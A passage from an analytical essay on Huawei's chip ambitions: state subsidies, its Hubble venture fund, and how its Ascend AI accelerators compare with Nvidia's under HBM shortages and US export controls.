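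Beijing, meanwhile, is trying to tighten its control. The Big Fund's third phase, which began in 2024 with 344 billion yuan, is more centralised, probably to prevent a repeat of earlier misconduct, according to The Strategist's *China strengthens state direction in latest semiconductor-industry push*. It has also been slow to pay out, because corruption scandals have made officials cautious. In late 2025 the government launched another venture fund, which it hopes will mobilise up to a trillion yuan over fifteen to twenty years. According to *Innovation under Pressure*, central policy now favours merging small toolmakers into a few large ones. But local governments can resist mergers that would move control elsewhere or force them to admit a loss, so new provincial funds could make the duplication harder to undo.

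### How much support Huawei gets

Huawei gets help on a different scale, though the amount is disputed. In 2019 The Wall Street Journal calculated that the state had given it $75 billion. Huawei published a rebuttal, with an audit by a Columbia professor, and reported just over $800 million in government support in its 2024 accounts. Goldberg's *Huawei Deep Dive* in Digits to Dollars gives both figures, but they count different things.

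The Journal's $75 billion total covers direct subsidies, tax breaks, discounted property, export support and cheap loans. Huawei's figure covers only the support reported in its accounts for 2024. Spread evenly over the 32 years from Huawei's founding to 2019, the Journal's total comes to about $2.3 billion a year, nearly three times Huawei's figure. That gap is much smaller than the one between the headline numbers.

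Loans are especially hard to count. Suppose a state bank lends Huawei $1 billion at three percentage points below the market rate. Huawei saves $30 million a year, but someone adding up state finance might count the whole billion, and the company's accounts might show no subsidy. Goldberg therefore considers Huawei's defence incomplete. He thinks the company probably plays down its many affiliates in its accounts, and that it benefits at the very least from China's artificially low interest rates.

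Money for chip factories may have made the official figure even less informative. Hmaidi cites reports that the central and Shenzhen governments had provided $30 billion since 2021 for Huawei to build fabs or help other companies build them. If other companies own those fabs, much of the money would not appear in Huawei's accounts.

Some of the most valuable state support is a protected home market, and neither the $75 billion nor the $800 million includes its value. Goldberg points out that the government strongly encourages China's mobile operators, all of them state-owned, to buy Huawei equipment. Hmaidi adds that during the 4G era, regulators issued licences only for a Chinese-backed standard that European suppliers did not offer.

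### Hubble

Huawei also invests in companies through its venture capital arm, Hubble, which it founded in 2019, just as the US sanctions began. According to Interconnected's *Is Huawei a Top-Tier VC?*, this broke a rule of Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, who had opposed investing in suppliers because he wanted to choose the best ones objectively.

Nobody outside Huawei seems to know how many companies Hubble has invested in. Goldberg's 2024 list has 74, but he is fairly sure it is incomplete, and sources he considers reliable put the number at 200 to 300. MERICS's *Profile* of Huawei counts 97. TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Invests in 60+ Chinese Chip Firms* (2025), citing Nikkei, counts more than 60 but includes only companies related to semiconductors.

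The reported size of the fund is harder to believe. Goldberg puts it at 300 billion yuan ($42 billion) and says it is unclear how much of this Hubble has invested. Even with 300 holdings, that would average a billion yuan each. But Hubble invested only 82 million yuan in RSLaser, which makes light sources for lithography machines, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei investment subsidiary buys 40 companies in 3 years* (2021). Interconnected put the whole fund at 2.7 billion yuan in October 2020, less than a hundredth of Goldberg's figure. Hubble has surely grown since, and some of its stakes have risen in value, but the 300 billion may well include other Huawei investments.

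Goldberg looked for the reported 300 billion in Huawei's accounts and couldn't find it. By that point in the *Deep Dive*, he describes it as money that Huawei "has invested", which is a stronger claim than his evidence supports. The balance sheet includes just under 200 billion yuan of "equity securities and beneficiary positions". He thought this looked about right, but it could also be ordinary cash management. He couldn't trace the investments through the cash flow statement either, and the annual report lists only about two dozen subsidiaries and gives no detail on venture holdings.

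Hubble matters regardless of the total because its investments usually come with orders from Huawei. Interconnected gives the example of C&Q, a struggling maker of antenna filters whose revenue rose elevenfold in 2019, almost entirely because of Huawei. Huawei also sends its own engineers into some of these companies. An ordinary venture fund can't provide a demanding customer, which a young toolmaker probably needs more than cash.

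### "Aligned, but independent"

Goldberg describes Huawei's relationship with the state as "Aligned, but independent". He compares the company to American defence contractors in the 1950s, which followed government policy but had aims of their own. If the state controlled Huawei, he argues, the company would look like China's state-owned enterprises, with too many staff and dusty offices. Instead it competes with the best companies in the world.

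Other analysts think the state directs Huawei more closely. Hmaidi describes Huawei as the leader of a "national team" in chips and cites reports that top officials directly ordered it to take on the role. She therefore finds its claim to be an ordinary private company less credible. *Innovation under Pressure* names Huawei's patrons as the National Development and Reform Commission (China's main planning agency), Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang and ultimately Xi Jinping.

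Goldberg's argument about dusty offices doesn't really answer this, since a well-run company can still take orders from the state. But Huawei had its own reasons to build a supply chain, and it founded Hubble two years before the state funding that Hmaidi reports. Huawei also influences the state. According to *Innovation under Pressure*, the central authorities pushed SMIC into giving Huawei most of its advanced capacity, while the industry ministry, which oversees the Big Fund, worried that Huawei had too much power. "Aligned" therefore seems right, but "independent" fits Huawei's phones and cars better than its chip factories, which it might not be building on this scale without state money and political backing.

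That backing has made Huawei enemies among Chinese companies. Goldberg reports in Digits to Dollars that many of them deeply distrust it in private, whatever the state media say about it. When it moved into cloud computing, Alibaba, Baidu and the telecoms operators all pushed back, and it never reached the top tier. Chipmakers now complain that Huawei's affiliates poach their engineers. *Innovation under Pressure* describes an industry splitting into two camps, one around Huawei and one around SMIC, which compete for funding and influence. If Huawei's new fabs in Shenzhen succeed, Huawei could move most of its advanced orders there from SMIC. The state would then have paid for two rival foundries, though neither has reached the leading edge so far.

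## Whether Huawei's Ascend chips are good enough

Goldberg thinks Huawei can achieve many of its goals without a leading-edge foundry. In the *Huawei Deep Dive* in Digits to Dollars, he wrote that Huawei's chipmaking tools would very likely be "good enough" even if they didn't match its competitors' tools, and he used its Ascend AI accelerators as a case study. He finds the chips and their manufacturing process fairly unsophisticated compared with TSMC's best work, but "viable for Huawei today".

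### Sixteen data centres instead of one

Goldberg argues that Huawei can make up for weaker chips by using more of them, because AI work can run on many chips at once. The extra chips cost money, but capital costs Huawei almost nothing. Huawei's effort also serves government policy goals more than the commercial goal of building an alternative to TSMC and its customers. A system too expensive for an American company could therefore still serve its purpose in China.

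He illustrates this with a chip one sixteenth as powerful as Nvidia's latest. He writes that Huawei could probably afford to build 16 data centres to compete, though he says he is "obviously oversimplifying".

The figure of one-sixteenth is an illustration, but it isn't far off. The research group Epoch AI compares Huawei's Ascend 950 with Nvidia's B300 by peak speed in petaFLOPS, or thousands of trillions of calculations per second. With 4-bit numbers, the least precise format, the B300 reaches 13.5 and the Ascend 950 reaches 2, which makes the B300 just under seven times as fast. Epoch AI expects the gap to grow to about 17.5 times in 2027.

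Even supporters of the export controls accept that Huawei can combine weaker chips. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology at the National Security Council under President Biden, recalled in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that officials had assumed Huawei could do so without any loss. He argued that the problem was quantity, since putting 15,000 chips in one system gives Huawei little advantage if it can make only four such systems.

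### Power, networking and software

Using more chips takes more electricity. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system, which links 384 Ascend 910C chips, draws nearly four times as much power as Nvidia's comparable system, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. This is probably the easiest drawback for China to manage. In his July 2026 issue of Digits to Dollars, Goldberg mentions Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia that has more data centres per head than anywhere else in the world, partly because of government policy. He expects someone will eventually write about China's "Ghost Data Centers", as people once wrote about its ghost cities.

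Networking is harder. In September 2026 Huawei presented a system that connects 4,096 of its next chips, the Ascend 960. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reported that a new optical design replaces 40,000 conventional optical modules with 5,500 units and saves 550 kilowatts. The conventional design would have needed almost ten modules per chip, and each module draws power and can fail.

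Large systems also slow down some kinds of work. Nvidia connects 72 chips so that any of them can exchange data with any other at full speed. As Epoch AI explains, Huawei can't do this across the 8,192 chips of its Atlas 950 SuperPoD. It puts 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in the full system, and data travelling between distant chips passes through shared links that may be congested. This matters less for "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only a few of their many parts for each piece of text and send many very small messages. Huawei doesn't publish the measurements that would show how well the system handles other work.

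In his July note, Goldberg wrote that Huawei had the most prominent display at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where it commercially released a cluster of 1,024 cards that share a pool of memory. Huawei had already published research on the design, but he believed this was the first public demonstration of a working system. DIGITIMES's *Huawei to unveil largest Ascend SuperPoD at Xi-opened WAIC* identified the system on display as the Atlas 950 SuperPoD. Since 64 times 16 is 1,024, Huawei may have shown one of the eight pods. The demonstration is good evidence that Huawei can build the hardware, but little evidence of how fast a large job would run on all eight.

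Software may be the biggest of these handicaps. Most AI developers write for Nvidia's CUDA, and Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is much less mature. When the Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. DeepSeek then optimised its V4 model, released in April 2026, to run on Ascend. It has also published tools that let developers use the same Python interface for Nvidia and Huawei chips, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026).

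Much of this progress is in inference, or running finished models, rather than training new ones. That may be enough for many purposes. SemiAnalysis points out that a company can train a model on one kind of chip and serve it on another, so Chinese companies could keep their scarce Nvidia chips for training and use Ascend chips for inference.

### Converting Ascends into H100s

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, which matches a Wall Street Journal report of Huawei's own plans. To compare this with Nvidia's output, Epoch AI converts both into equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022.

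The Ascend 950 reaches 1 petaFLOPS with 8-bit numbers and the H100 reaches 1.979, so each Ascend 950 counts as 0.505 of an H100. The older 910C doesn't support that format, so its comparison has to use 16-bit numbers. CloudMatrix reaches 300 petaFLOPS with 384 chips, or 0.78 per chip. An H100 reaches 0.989, so each 910C counts as about 0.79 of an H100. The 950's two versions, the PR and the DT, have the same processor but different memory.

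| Chip | Units in 2026 | H100s per unit | Total in H100s | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | 0.505 | 379,000 | Slower memory, not HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | 0.505 | 121,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | 0.505 | 40,000 | Smuggled HBM |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 0.79 | 340,000 | Stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM |
| All | 1,500,000 | | 880,000 | |

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips in the same year, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's output is therefore 3.8% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the top of Epoch AI's range. The split between Ascend models is uncertain, and the smuggling figures are largely guesswork. The method also ignores software and memory speed, so it probably makes Huawei look stronger than it is. Tom's Hardware rates the 950PR more highly, between the H100 and its successor, the H200. But the 950 needs 4-bit numbers to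 match the H100's 8-bit performance, and some jobs need the higher precision.

These figures allow a rough test of the 16 data centres. Suppose an American company fills one data centre with 100,000 B300s. At the current ratio of 6.75 to one, Huawei would need 675,000 Ascend 950s to match it, or 63% of the 950s it is expected to make in 2026. Huawei could then match one or two such data centres a year, while Nvidia makes enough chips to fill 59. At Goldberg's ratio of 16 to one, Huawei would need 1.6 million 950s to match a single data centre, which is more than its expected output for the year.

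### Memory that money can't yet buy

The shortage is mainly of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In September 2025 SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC would soon be able to make millions of Ascend processors a year. With enough HBM, Huawei could have built more than five million 910Cs in 2026. But SemiAnalysis expected the memory maker CXMT to produce only enough HBM for 250,000 to 300,000, and thought Huawei would fall short of a million without more foreign memory.

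This was a good forecast for HBM, since Epoch AI later estimated that Chinese HBM will supply 240,000 Ascends in 2026. The forecast was too low for Ascend as a whole, partly because Huawei designed the 950PR to use slower memory. When an AI model answers a question, it first processes the whole prompt, which takes a lot of calculation, and then writes the answer piece by piece, which requires constant reading from memory. Huawei built the 950PR for processing prompts and kept its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which is better at writing answers. Chinese internet companies ordered the 950PR even though SemiAnalysis had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models and large-scale use. This is probably the best evidence for Goldberg's argument, because Huawei found a way around a shortage and its customers accepted the compromise.

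But the compromise hasn't removed the shortage. By September 2026 Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255) for a 950DT card, 20% to 50% more than two months earlier, according to a Reuters report relayed in China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). The price of the 950PR had risen from about 60,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 80,000, and that of the 910C from about 90,000 to more than 110,000, according to *华为、寒武纪等被曝对AI芯片涨价*, from the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网).

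Epoch AI had assumed that the 950DT would cost $20,000. At that price, a $40,000 B300 would provide 3.4 times as much computing power per dollar and the same memory speed per dollar. With the 950DT at $37,255, the B300 provides 6.3 times as much computing power per dollar and about twice as much memory speed per dollar.

Cheap capital helps Huawei pay these prices. In the short run, though, extra money mostly affects which chipmaker gets the memory, because CXMT can't expand quickly and rivals such as Cambricon want the same HBM. Over several years, money can buy more production. Epoch AI uses a forecast that CXMT will use 100,000 wafers a month for HBM by the end of 2028, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025. Even then, Huawei would produce about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia if it relied on Chinese HBM alone. Smuggling in ten times as much HBM as its domestic suppliers provide would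 raise this to about 11%.

Goldberg's July issue of Digits to Dollars puts CXMT's total memory capacity much higher, at 720,000 wafers a month, rising to just over a million by the end of the year. These figures are almost certainly wrong. SemiAnalysis put the company's capacity at a little over 250,000 in September 2025, and Epoch AI's figures imply about 330,000 at the end of 2026. Dividing Goldberg's figures by three gives 240,000 and about 333,000, so he may have mistaken quarterly figures for monthly ones. In any case, only about a tenth of CXMT's capacity goes to HBM.

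### Processors from TSMC

Goldberg treats Ascend as an example of what Huawei and SMIC can make together. But the *Deep Dive* also says Huawei seems to be getting chips from TSMC through "thinly veiled third parties", which weakens the example considerably.

SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculation, from TSMC in violation of export controls. Epoch AI names Sophgo as the intermediary for about $500 million of wafers. An Ascend 910B contains one die, and a 910C contains two. By SemiAnalysis's count, Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. Those chips contain roughly two million dies, so TSMC could have made all of them, even if many more were lost in packaging.

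SMIC did make some Ascend chips, but nobody outside the companies seems to know how many. McGuire said he didn't know. He also pointed out that in 2019 Huawei designed what was, on paper, the world's most powerful AI chip, and TSMC made it. Huawei's difficulty since then has been manufacturing, and total Ascend shipments can't show how well SMIC has dealt with it. In 2025 the US Commerce Department estimated that Huawei could make 200,000 AI chips a year, while SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to make enough dies that year for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs.

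The Ascend 950 should be a better test, because Epoch AI expects Huawei to rely much more on SMIC for it. Huawei has also made the chip easier to manufacture by shrinking each of its two dies from about 665 to 400 square millimetres. The chance that a die has no defects falls exponentially with its area. In Epoch AI's example, a phone processor of 137 square millimetres has an assumed yield of 70%. The same process would yield 0.7^(665/137), or 18%, for the old Ascend die and 0.7^(400/137), or 35%, for the new one. Huawei has accepted a weaker chip to get more working ones, much as Goldberg's argument would suggest. If Huawei does ship 1.07 million 950s in 2026, SMIC will have to supply more than two million good dies, and the doubts about SMIC's ability to make AI chips in quantity will look overdone.

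### Demand for Ascend

Chinese companies are buying Huawei's AI chips. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei expected about $12 billion of AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, because of orders from companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. In September 2025, the state broadcaster CGTN (2025) reported that Huawei had deployed more than 300 of its 384-chip systems. A year later, Huawei put the number at more than 1,000, or about 384,000 chips if all the systems are full. Liang (2026) reported in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* that the 910C had sold out by the end of August 2026, but added that domestic chips still couldn't fully replace Nvidia's H200.

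Beijing has discouraged customers from buying Nvidia chips, so these orders aren't evidence that they prefer Ascend. Epoch AI finds that Chinese AI companies still choose Nvidia chips when they can get them. This hardly matters for Goldberg's argument, because a chip for a protected market only has to be usable.

But Huawei hasn't yet met its stated goal of satisfying long-term demand for computing with the process nodes available in mainland China. In October 2026 its rotating chairman, Eric Xu, admitted Ascend supply was still far short of domestic demand and said he had no plans for a full expansion abroad, according to 虎嗅网. Based on Huawei's own data, he thought Ascend had probably overtaken Nvidia in China, but he gave no market share. His colleague Richard Yu said China's advanced factories couldn't make enough chips for both phones and AI.

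### Are the restrictions on Nvidia working?

In May 2026 Goldberg wrote of the GPU restrictions in Digits to Dollars, and his verdict was "Sortof. Maybe. Possibly not." He kept his reasoning for paying subscribers. In the free part of the issue, he wrote that the official view in China was that the restrictions had greatly helped Nvidia's Chinese competitors, but that the reality was "much more complicated".

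Evidence since then suggests he was right to hesitate. The restrictions on Nvidia's chips have sent customers to Huawei, and Nvidia warned investors in August that its absence was helping competitors win over developers. But restrictions on HBM have left Huawei unable to supply them all. Chinese companies also have other sources of computing power, including the smuggled chips that Nanos and colleagues traced through Southeast Asia, so Ascend accounts for only part of their progress in AI.

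Nvidia's legal sales to China briefly recovered. Washington began allowing case-by-case exports of the H200 in January 2026, but no chips had arrived by spring because American rules required customers to use them inside China, while Beijing wanted them used abroad. In August, the first limited deliveries reached ByteDance and Tencent. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company's American licence was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

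Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, said it had stopped shipping them and had no current plans to resume, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), but she gave no reason. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong at the time because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. An H200 calculates as fast as an H100 and has more memory, so those chips have about two thirds of the computing power that Epoch AI expects from all the Ascends Huawei makes in 2026. Beijing is keeping them out during a severe shortage, which strongly supports Goldberg's view that policy comes before commercial return.
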